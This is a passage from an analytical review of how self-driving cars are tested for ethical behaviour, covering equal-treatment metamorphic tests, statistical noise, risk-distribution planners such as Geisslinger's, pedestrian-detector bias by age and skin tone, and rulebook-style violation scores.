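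It also matters whether the collisions were unavoidable. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop. If the car had that much room, or a clear path around both people, hitting the girl was an ordinary safety failure.

Tang and colleagues report no check of whether the collision could have been avoided. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which describes a tool for generating crash scenarios, includes a simple check of whether a generic controller had room or time to avoid the collision in the last 2 seconds before impact, assuming braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. The developers chose the thresholds roughly and treat the result as weak evidence. The window would also be too short for the VTD demonstration. At 100 km/h a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds but needs about 59 to stop at that braking rate, so even a car that had failed to respond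 to a visible pedestrian for ten seconds would appear to have had no time to stop.

### Separating age from position

In the first demonstration the woman was ahead and the girl was on the left, so age and position varied together. The car may have a habit of steering left around anything in front of it, and would then have hit whoever was standing there. Swapping the two people tests this:

| Possible explanation | Woman ahead, girl on left | Girl ahead, woman on left |
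|---|---|---|
| The car steers left around any obstacle | Hits the girl | Hits the woman |
| The car favours adults | Hits the girl | Hits the girl |
| The car fails to detect children | Hits the girl | Hits the girl |

If the car hits the woman after the swap, age probably made no difference, and the pair satisfies the equal-treatment formula. The published demonstration gives only the first column of outcomes, so it cannot rule out the steering habit and lacks the comparison that Tang and colleagues' formula requires.

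A swap tests one attribute at a time. To separate the effects of several attributes, a tester could vary them all across many scenarios and estimate the average effect of each. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of this kind, with 10,000 dilemmas and nine factors, including age, legality and whether the car has to swerve. The subjects were language models answering questions, which takes much less computing than simulating a vehicle. But an unavoidable collision takes only a few seconds to simulate, so a smaller study with simulated vehicles should be practical.

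The boar case also needs a swap, but for a different reason. A car that always steers the same way, regardless of where the pedestrian and the boar are, would hit the pedestrian in half of a balanced set of runs. This would satisfy the equal-treatment formula but violate the animal formula, which requires the car to favour the human. A swap could therefore confirm the violation even if the car has no bias towards boars.

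### Noise and the number of runs

Taken literally, the equal-treatment formula makes no allowance for noise, which can be considerable. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the simulator CARLA. Although they compared only the number of traffic infractions and crashes in each run, 40 scenarios gave inconsistent results. At one junction, the same car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes hit another vehicle. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, all 200 scenarios gave the same result every time.

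The number of pedestrian collisions never varied in CARLA, but this may be weak evidence that a moral test would give consistent results, because the number would also have stayed constant if the car never hit a pedestrian. A scenario with two people in the way is probably more sensitive, because a difference of a few centimetres may change which way the car steers.

*DeepTest* (2017), an early application of metamorphic testing to self-driving cars, explains that a tight tolerance produces many false alarms while a loose one misses real faults. It allowed steering to vary within the driving model's usual error. Cheng and colleagues also found direct comparison of paths unreliable, and compared them on a coarser grid based on lanes. That works for choosing routes but could hide a moral difference, because a car that passes women 40 centimetres closer than men may stay in the same lane throughout.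 A tester could instead run the source scenario repeatedly, measure how much the trajectories vary, and count a difference only when the follow-up runs fall clearly outside that range.

The animal and traffic-law formulas compare probabilities, so testing them requires repeated runs from the start. Suppose a tester runs the boar scenario 20 times, with the positions balanced, and the car hits either the human or the boar, but not both, each time. If the car were equally likely to hit either, the probability of 14 or more human hits would be about 0.058. This one-sided p-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. For 15 or more human hits, it is about 0.021. A single video of the car hitting the human is very weak evidence, because a car equally likely to hit either would do that half the time.

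Twenty runs are also too few to detect a moderate bias reliably. A car that hits the human 70% of the time would reach 15 hits in only about 42% of 20-run experiments. With 40 runs, the chance of detecting the bias rises to about 80%. *CARE Drive* (2026), which evaluates whether AI driving models respond to reasons, reports 30 runs per condition. In one condition the model never overtook a cyclist, but 0 in 30 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true overtaking rate of nearly 10%.

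If the simulator and the driving system are both deterministic, repetition doesn't help, because the car does the same thing in all 20 runs and the probability in the formula is either 0 or 1. The tester would have to vary something harmless, such as the starting distance, and the probability would then depend on the range of distances chosen. Tang and colleagues do not say where the randomness in their formulas comes from.

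An automated search makes false alarms more likely. If a framework tests 1,000 pairs at the 5% level, it will flag about 50 even if the car treats everyone alike. A search that keeps the most suspicious scenarios and mutates them further will tend to collect chance results along with real faults. Each stored violation therefore needs new runs to confirm it. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running every scenario several times where resources allow and comparing the results with statistical tests.

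### What a violation reveals about the car

Even a well-replicated violation may not reveal a preference. In both scenarios in the table above, a car that favours adults hits the same person as a car that fails to detect children. Poor detection is a realistic possibility, since *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a detector tested in CARLA did worse on child-sized figures, while gender and skin tone had little effect.

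The vehicle's physical limits can also produce an apparent choice. If a pedestrian is 28 metres away, roughly as in the San Francisco file, a car at 100 km/h arrives in about a second. To move one lane sideways (about 3.5 metres) in that time, it would need a sideways acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. A car that goes straight on may therefore have been unable to turn. A tester could check this by replacing the driving system with scripted steering and seeing whether the car can reach each outcome.

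The cause makes no difference to the girl. It is unacceptable for a car to hit children more often than adults in the same position, whether the fault lies in a camera or in a planning rule, and testing the whole vehicle is a good way to catch both. But the cause does affect the remedy and what a tester may conclude. Tang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that the car "chose" to hit the pedestrian, because they do not report whether the driving system had any information about age or species to base a choice on.

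They do suggest that root-cause analysis of the stored cases could then find the module responsible. One way to start is to bypass perception, as Cheng and colleagues did by giving their driving system perfect information about its surroundings directly from the simulator. If the car stopped favouring the woman when given such information, the fault would probably lie in detection. Yousefizadeh and colleagues instead fit readable if-then rules to the stored cases. A rule might show that a violation becomes more severe when the pedestrian is short and the car is travelling fast.

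Noise also complicates this work. In delta debugging, an engineer removes parts of a failing test one by one to find the smallest version that still fails. If the failure comes and goes between identical runs, the engineer cannot be sure that removing a part made it disappear. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem in three systems, including a mobile robot.

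### Changing the simulator and adding relations

Tang and colleagues tested only one driving system. They answer this possible objection by saying that testers can replace both the ADS and the simulator, and suggest using Apollo, an open-source system from Baidu, with the LGSVL simulator. The procedure is general enough for this, but Apollo and LGSVL would introduce their own noise into the results. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports tests of Apollo in LGSVL in which identical inputs often gave different results, partly because Apollo is not deterministic.

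Switching simulators can even change whether a system passes a test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping model that passed on one road in the Udacity simulator and failed on the same road in two others. A moral violation that appears in several simulators would be much more convincing than one found in VTD alone. Testers who mainly want repeatability could look for a deterministic simulator, and *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) notes that some commercial vendors claim to offer one.

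The other reply is that testers can add more moral rules, provided these are "universally recognized and widely accepted". That condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that universal moral principles do not exist. Very broad rules, such as sparing a human rather than a boar, may meet it, but few rules for harder choices will.

Judging whether a metamorphic relation is right is now harder than generating one. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to extract relations from traffic rules automatically. Its developers asked three experts to rate how well each relation matched its written rule. A new moral relation often has no written rule to compare it with, and experts who agreed that a formula matched a moral principle might still reject the principle.

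### Later work

No larger trial of Tang and colleagues' method seems to have appeared by late 2026. *STCLocker* (2025) cites their paper but tests whether automated vehicles block one another. The closest successor applies the equal-treatment idea to the everyday decision of whether to stop for someone who wants to cross.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested the language models that some researchers propose using to make decisions for cars. They had reason to expect bias because an American study found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield. They turned street images into 3,157 short written scenes, removed any mention of the pedestrian's personal characteristics, and then added one description at a time, such as "female" or "wheelchair user". The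 rest of the text stayed the same, which avoids the problem of position in the comparison between the woman and the girl. They also used each model's most probable answer, so the same scene always produced the same decision.

Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender and for 61% when it described them as female. It stopped for 10% of those described as paralysed. The other models usually stopped for nearly everyone, though all of them stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. Llama-3.1, for example, stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category.

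With thousands of scenes, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, such as the gaps of about half a percentage point that GPT-4o showed between some religions. Yoldas and colleagues compared the rates with chi-square tests, which treat the groups as independent samples, although every group contained the same scenes. A paired test, which counts the scenes where changing the description reverses the decision, would fit the design better. The disability comparison covers 14 conditions, including the one with no description, which makes 91 possible pairs. Even in an unbiased model, four or five pairs would probably differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The fall to 10% is too large for these problems to explain.

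The models answered yes or no to written scenes, which is very different from controlling a vehicle. Apart from GPT-4o, they were small enough to run on a car's own computer. Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that interpret images, although it is hard to find two photographs that differ only in the pedestrian. They kept images in which the model itself judged that the person wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. They then asked the model whether the car should stop and, in a separate question, what the person's age, ethnicity and other characteristics were. The typical stopping rate ranged from about 1% to 30% depending on the model, even though each model had just judged that stopping was necessary. Stopping rates also varied with the characteristics that the models guessed. But the photographs showed different streets, so other differences between them may explain part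 of the variation.

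## Measuring who bears the risk

Some engineers and ethicists hold that the morality of driving depends mainly on how a vehicle distributes risk, which a tester can measure on every run, with or without a crash. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an announcement from the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, applies this view even to routine decisions such as when to brake and how much distance to keep.

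### Three measures of shared risk

In symbols, the risk to road user i is Rᵢ = pᵢ × Hᵢ, the probability of a collision times the expected harm. Harm here runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury the scale covers). A cyclist with a 2% chance of a collision and an expected harm of 0.5 has a risk of 0.010. For n road users, a tester can summarise the separate risks in several ways:

- total risk: R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ
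- greatest individual risk: the largest Rᵢ
- inequality of risk: the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of road users

These measures can disagree. Suppose a car can follow either of two trajectories past the same three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Greatest | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0 |
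| Trajectory B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

Trajectory B reduces the total risk by a fifth, so a tester who wants the least expected harm would choose it. But it gives person 3 more than twice the risk that anyone bears under A, so a tester who cares most about the person at greatest risk would choose A.

The extra measures also show a difference between the two lane positions in the example of the car overtaking a cyclist while a motorcycle approaches. The total risk was 7 units in both positions, but moving towards the middle reduces the greatest individual risk from 6 to 4 and the difference between the two riders' risks from 5 to 1.

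Inequality alone is a poor measure of how well a system distributes risk. It scores a risk of 0.020 for each of three people as better than risks of 0.010, 0.010 and 0.019, although all three are safer in the second case. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

None of the three measures depends on who bears which risk. If a passenger and a cyclist swapped risks, all three results would stay the same, even though the passenger chose the journey and benefits from it. A tester worried about risk being shifted to vulnerable groups therefore has to keep the individual figures and record the type of road user for each.

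### Geisslinger's ethical planner

This approach comes from driving software, not from testing. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) proposed a cost function that combines overall risk, priority for the worst-off and equal treatment. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built around an extended version of that function, and the journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

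At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the one with the lowest cost. The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts other road users' most likely paths and the uncertainty around them.

The harm estimate starts from the change of speed that a collision would cause. For road user A struck by road user B, it is

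Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 36 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 18 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 17 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. A second formula converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

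Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is struck. H is roughly the probability of an injury doctors would class as serious or worse. The model leaves out property damage, age, gender and quality of life.

A trajectory lasts several seconds, and the danger to a cyclist changes during that time. The planner uses the highest value because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so adding them would count much of the danger twice. This is reasonable over a short planning horizon. But in a test of a whole journey, a car that followed a cyclist too closely for a minute could get the same score as one that did so for a second, so a tester should also record the duration.

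One of the planner's five principles is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner can choose a trajectory that exceeds this limit only if no better kind of trajectory exists, so a car might have to stay behind a group of cyclists instead of making a risky overtake. If no trajectory is acceptable, the planner drops comfort and progress from its calculation and minimises only the risk cost.

The other principles are terms in that cost, including the average risk, which ranks trajectories in the same way as the total, and the inequality measure above. The term for the worst-off uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, so it can rank trajectories differently from the greatest individual risk. Suppose that everyone in trajectory A has a 2% chance of a collision with harm 0.5, while person 3 in trajectory B has a 5.5% chance of one with harm 0.4. The risks are still 0.010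 and 0.022, but the worst-off term is lower for B, at 0.4 rather than 0.5, so it favours B.

Possible harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, so Geisslinger and colleagues raise the greatest harm to a power, γ, to shrink it. Giving these three terms equal weights does not give the principles equal influence, because the choice of γ can decide the outcome. With equal weights and a γ of 1, the total is 0.510 for trajectory A and about 0.422 for B (assuming that the greatest harm in B is person 3's), so the planner would choose B, which has the lower total. With a γ of 10, the total is about 0.011 for A and 0.022 for B, so the planner would choose A.

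Under the last principle, responsibility, the planner gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. A pedestrian who runs into the road illegally might have a responsibility value of 0.5, which would halve the weight of their risk in the average. Drivers of heavy vehicles get a small responsibility value however well they behave, because they bring more danger to the road. A driver who could run into the vehicle ahead also bears more responsibility than the driver in front.

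### What the 2,000 scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic situations. Some scenarios came from recordings of real roads, and researchers had built others by hand to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the principle of responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not respond to the car, and gave the remaining principles equal weight.

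Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about the same risk and other people, especially vulnerable road users, to much less. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

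This is good evidence that the planner does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence that it protects people. The risk scores come from the same model whose risk estimates the planner minimises, so an error in the model would affect both. Harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent check, and by that measure the advantage over the selfish planner largely disappeared for people outside the vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

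Averaging also makes the same danger count for less when more people are nearby. Suppose a car and a cyclist are alone on a road, with risks of 0 and 0.020. The average is 0.010. If 18 people are standing safely on the pavement, the average falls to 0.001, although the cyclist is in the same danger. When the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress, the cyclist's danger counts for a tenth as much in that term. The inequality term shrinks in the same way. A tester who used these formulas could give a car a better score for a close pass on a busy street than on an empty one, so the sum of the risks is safer to report.

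Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised how the planner combines its principles. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that some principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The choice between A and B is an example. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but the answer depends on weights that the principles do not supply.

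### Risk from other people's perspectives

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticise planners for estimating risk only from the automated vehicle's own perspective. For example, an automated car might overtake a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and then pull in ahead. The automated car's sensors may show plenty of room, but the driver of the slower vehicle has had no warning that another car is there.

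Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each pair of vehicles. One uses the automated vehicle's uncertainty about where the other will go, and the other uses an estimate of the other driver's uncertainty about the automated vehicle. The egoistic cost averages the first kind of risk over all the other road users, and the altruistic cost averages the second. The collective cost is halfway between them:

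J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The planner evaluates a short period ahead, weights each moment in it, and balances the chosen measure of risk against keeping to its route and intended speed.

The study used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 from recordings of an American highway. Because no good model exists of how uncertain other drivers are about what a car will do, Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. They ran the altruistic and collective planners at all three levels in each scenario, but ran the egoistic planner only once because the uncertainty does not affect it, for a total of 4,781 runs.

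Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty, but raised its own vehicle's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put its own vehicle in much more danger without consistently protecting others much better than the collective planner did.

Consideration for others slowed the car only slightly. In the T-junction scenarios, the egoistic car travelled 52.3 metres on average and the collective car between 51.7 and 52.0. The collective car drove more assertively when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and in one merging scenario it accelerated into a narrow gap. When other drivers were less certain what it would do, it slowed down and merged behind the next vehicle.

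Apart from scaling, the collective cost adds up everyone's risk of a collision with the automated vehicle, so it would favour trajectory B over A. Despite its name, it does not measure equality. A planner designed to minimise this quantity scored well on it, as expected. The more useful finding is how much other people gained from a modest increase in the car's own risk.

The finding covers a narrow range of driving. T-junctions make up 80% of the scenarios, none of the three sets was chosen to study pedestrians or cyclists, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. The model also assumes that other drivers' best guess about the car's path is correct, however uncertain they are. It therefore does not account for a driver who is confident, just before the car turns, that it will go straight on.

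Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences between road users in both uncertainty and severity. They seem to be right about uncertainty. But the planner's harm model calculates very different changes of speed for a cyclist and a car in the same collision, so it does account for differences in severity.

A tester can estimate the risk of a collision between a car and a cyclist without choosing either one's perspective, because the collision is a single event whose probability can be estimated directly in a simulator. The tester could stop the run as the car draws level with the cyclist, continue it 1,000 times with different wobbles taken from data on real cyclists, and count the collisions. If four runs end in a collision, with an average harm of 0.3 to the cyclist, the cyclist's risk at that moment is 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.0012. This estimate does not depend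 on the car's own predictions, though it leaves out how frightened the cyclist is, which may also matter.

This independence matters because a planner can distribute only the risk it has information about. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner assigns that person no risk on any trajectory, and the car may drive towards them even though the planner's calculations look fair.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

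In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) used methods from fairness testing to study unequal detection by eight programs that find pedestrians in camera images. Four were general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four were built for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet).

The 8,311 images came from the CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100k collections, with EuroCity's day and night images treated as separate datasets. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians' apparent gender and age group, and a third helped settle disagreements. Skin tone labels already existed, but only for BDD100k. In all, the team had 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone.

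The main measure was the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed pedestrians / (detected pedestrians + missed pedestrians)

A detection counted if the box the program drew and the correct box shared more than half of the area they covered together.

In its final version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports in the abstract that the proportion of undetected children is "20.14% higher compared to adults". This is a difference in percentage points. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so a child was about 85% more likely to be missed. The gap in the earlier version was 19.67 points, so the result for age hardly changed.

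In the earlier version, all eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults in all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Only 591 of the age labels were for children. To check whether this imbalance had distorted the result, the team randomly removed up to 80% of the adults. The gap remained significant for every detector.

Detectors with similar gaps in percentage points can have very different ratios. Faster R-CNN missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults, while PRNet missed about 61% and 44%. The gaps are 21 and 17 points, but Faster R-CNN was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, and PRNet only 1.4 times as likely. A buyer who compared only the ratios would choose PRNet, even though it missed more than twice the share of children that Faster R-CNN did.

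The results for skin tone are much less uniform. The earlier version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 points, and this finding gave the paper its title. Nearly all of that average came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of about 31 and 28 points. The average gap across the other six was about 0.2 points.

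In the final version, the overall gap is 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. YOLOX and RetinaNet have much lower miss rates throughout. At medium image contrast, RetinaNet missed 8.6% of light-skinned pedestrians and 4.2% of dark-skinned ones, while CSP missed a slightly higher share of dark-skinned pedestrians.

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* still reports the earlier result, a gap of just over 7.5%, and attributes it largely to training images that show more light-skinned people. That explanation may be true of some detectors, but the final results show no average gap by skin tone.

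Gender made little difference in daylight. At night, average miss rates in the earlier version were about 37% for men and 40% for women. *Bias behind the Wheel* also reports significant gender bias at night.

### Size, pose and occlusion

Li, Sarro and colleagues think children are harder to detect mainly because they are small. Both children and undetected pedestrians tended to occupy smaller areas of the image. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres appears about as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. If apparent size is the whole explanation, a detector should miss the child and the adult equally often.

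Posture may also contribute. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. They used the recorded positions of each person's joints to determine automatically whether the legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. The dataset already included the direction each body faced. They then ran eight detectors, including ALFNet, CSP and MGAN from the earlier study.

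The detectors did worse on people who had their legs together, had straight elbows or were seen from the side. Someone with their legs together is often standing still, perhaps waiting at the kerb. A side view is typical of someone crossing in front of the car, which is a particularly dangerous time for detection to be worse.

The detectors missed people more often when their legs or feet were hidden than when their heads or arms were. At a confidence threshold of 50%, a hidden left ankle was associated with a rise of about 32 percentage points in ALFNet's miss rate and about 9 points in Cascade R-CNN's. A hidden nose was associated with a rise of only about 4 points for either detector. This matters for people stepping out from between parked cars, whose legs are often the last part to come into view.

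Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not compare children with adults, so their results point only to possible causes of the age gap. Occlusion probably does not explain most of the gap, because Li, Sarro and colleagues kept only pedestrians who were almost fully visible. Pose is a more likely cause if children stand or move differently from adults. Comparing children and adults of the same height in the image and in the same pose could test this.

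### From missed detections to collisions

A gap in detection does not necessarily lead to a gap in collisions. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the detection findings as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because they show a credible risk but no injury.

One reason is that a car has more than one chance to detect someone. The fairness studies score single images, but a camera takes many each second. If each image were an independent chance, a detector that missed 44% of children would miss the same child in ten images in a row about once in 3,700 attempts. With a 24% miss rate for adults, it would miss the same adult ten times in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts. The absolute gap almost disappears, although the ratio between the groups becomes much larger. But the chances are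 far from independent, since a child who is hard to detect in one image is usually hard to detect in the next. Many cars also have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not depend on clothing or daylight.

The effect also depends on speed. Suppose a detector reliably finds a pedestrian once they reach a certain height in the image, which happens at 60 metres for an adult and about 39 metres for a child. From 50 km/h a car can stop in about 12 metres, so it would stop in time for either. From 100 km/h it needs about 48 metres, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child at about 44 km/h. The difference in collision rates between adults and children would therefore be very large on a fast rural road, even if the same detector produced none in town.

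Later parts of the system can also make a detection error worse. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* describes the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the system classified a person first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Its prediction of the person's path changed with the label. A study that checked only whether the detector drew a box in the right place could have missed this fault.

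A tester has to run the whole vehicle to find out whether unequal detection leads to unequal danger. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* provides part of the method, although it measures only the detector's performance. It uses the CARLA simulator to change a pedestrian's body size, gender or skin tone while controlling the weather. It also treats distance and fog as possible confounders, whose effects could be mistaken for those of the pedestrian's attributes.

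A full test could apply the equal-treatment comparison to risk instead of trajectories by using a child-sized figure in one run and an adult-sized one in the other, with the same position, path and walking speed. The tester would feed simulated camera and lidar data to the complete driving system and repeat the pair at different vehicle speeds, distances and light levels. For each run, the tester would record when the car first brakes, how close it comes to the pedestrian and how fast it is travelling if it hits them. Collisions are rare, so braking point and closest distance would usually show a difference much sooner than impact speed.

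If the car brakes later for the child, the tester can bypass perception, as Cheng and colleagues did, to see whether the detector is the cause. Any remaining difference must come from elsewhere, such as a planner that predicts children's movements badly. The result still depends on how realistic the simulated children look to the detector, so a tester should confirm the most serious findings with dummies on a track.

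### Are the weights moral choices?

Every measure of risk needs a scale of harm, and critics can object that any such scale has moral choices built into it. Geisslinger and colleagues try to minimise these choices. For example, they decline to judge whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury. As a result, if two trajectories carry the same chance of serious injury and one is much more likely to kill, their model assigns both the same harm.

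A model that leaves out age underestimates the danger to older people, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to be seriously injured in the same collision. Including age would correct this, but the planner would then treat people differently by age, which ethics committees oppose and which conflicts with the law in many countries.

The usual reply is that explicit weights can at least be inspected. Every driving system distributes risk somehow, and a human driver does so mostly by instinct. When the weights are written down, a critic can change them and see what happens. For example, if only the average risk and the inequality measure count in the choice between trajectories A and B, the system chooses B only when the average has more than seven times the weight of inequality. Someone who finds B unacceptable can then say what weights they would accept.

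Inspection can also uncover mistakes. In the 2022 preprint, the formula for average risk divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but the printed formula for the responsibility discount does not. With three road users and a responsibility value of 0.5, a person with risk R contributes R/3 − R/2, or −R/6, to the two terms combined. As printed, these terms would reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. According to the surrounding text, the planner never does this without some other benefit, so the fault is probably a notation error. A similar fault would be much harder to find in a neural network trained to imitate human drivers.

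The weights can be open and still be wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their values to a future social consensus and suggest that different countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. Individual choice is hard to reconcile with the planner's purpose. The researchers built it partly because passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, and a passenger who could set the weights could recreate the selfish planner.

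The reply works better for tests than for cars. A manufacturer may keep its planner secret, or use one with no explicit weights, but a tester can still publish the scale used to judge it, report the individual risks, and state the range of weights over which the verdict holds.

Some verdicts hardly depend on the weights. Suppose a car passes 60 centimetres from a cyclist when the next lane is empty, and could have left 1.5 metres without slowing down or endangering anyone else. No sensible weighting would favour the closer pass. A tester could look for such cases by replaying each run with scripted alternatives, and fail the car whenever an alternative clearly reduces somebody's risk without making anyone worse off.

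## Testing ordinary driving against ranked rules

A driver also has to weigh things that a measure of risk leaves out, such as traffic law, passengers' comfort and other people's time. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives two real examples. A Waymo car swerved left, almost onto the wrong side of the road, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A self-driving Tesla moved into the oncoming lane to go round a large puddle. Most people would find the first manoeuvre easier to excuse.

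On one view, moral competence shows mainly in ordinary driving decisions, and testers should look for it there. Veljko Dubljević, who studies moral judgement in traffic, makes the related point in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions* that few people set out to hurt anyone on the road and that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions.

### Common sense as part of the driving test

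De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, propose testing an ADS's common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. They argue that we should probably not assume an ADS will use common sense in situations a test didn't cover, as everyone does with a learner driver after a short test. They think trolley-style dilemmas have limited use for engineers and lawyers, but they keep the idea that a well-chosen situation can reveal how a driver behaves.

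Their six criteria spell SPRUCE, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* points out. The vehicle's behaviour should be:

- safe: it does not harm others or put them at unreasonable risk
- predictable: people can anticipate its manoeuvres from how it has behaved before
- reasonable: it does not offend people's sense of logic or justice
- uniform: it treats situations alike when they seem alike
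- comfortable: it is smooth, both physically and psychologically
- explainable: people can follow why it did what it did

These criteria cover behaviour that a collision test would not measure. If a car slows near a crossing for an unrelated reason, a pedestrian may think it is giving way and step out. An opinion piece in CTech from Autobrains, a company that sells driving software, suggests other checks for routine driving, such as whether a car anticipates that a child near the kerb may run out or that a parked truck may hide pedestrians.

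De Freitas and colleagues describe the test only at a high level and link it to engineers, regulators and the wider public. Two of them, Andrea Censi and Emilio Frazzoli, had been more definite about who should decide. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), they and their co-authors argued that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. FiveAI, a developer of driving software, has proposed a way to run such tests. Companies would contribute scenarios to a central database for the regulator, and a published "digital highway code" would determine whether each run passes.

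The six criteria are too vague to serve as that code. Two examiners could easily disagree about whether a manoeuvre offended their sense of justice. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, Bryant Walker Smith, another of the six authors, had earlier suggested a more concrete approach to emergencies. A car rarely has enough information to predict who will be harmed, so engineers could instead assign weights to general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane. A rulebook makes this kind of idea precise.

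### Rules as violation scores

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. In their notation, Ξ is the set of possible outcomes, and each outcome x records how everyone in the scene moves. A rule is a function r that gives every outcome a score of zero or more. A score of r(x) = 0 means the car followed the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation.

The scores depend only on observable behaviour, so a tester can apply them to any car, including one whose planner contains no written rules. This is useful because, as *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out, the training objectives of planners that learn from data do not explicitly encode traffic law.

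Someone still has to choose each formula. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues reject a score of either 0 or 1, because it wouldn't favour a smaller violation when a car has to break the limit. They suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the greatest excess speed. With the second formula, driving at 50 km/h for ten seconds scores 50, and so does driving at 95 km/h for one second. Chang and colleagues square the greatest excess and ignore the duration, so the faster drive scores far worse, at 2,500 compared with 25. But an hour at 50 km/h scores the same as ten seconds at that speed.

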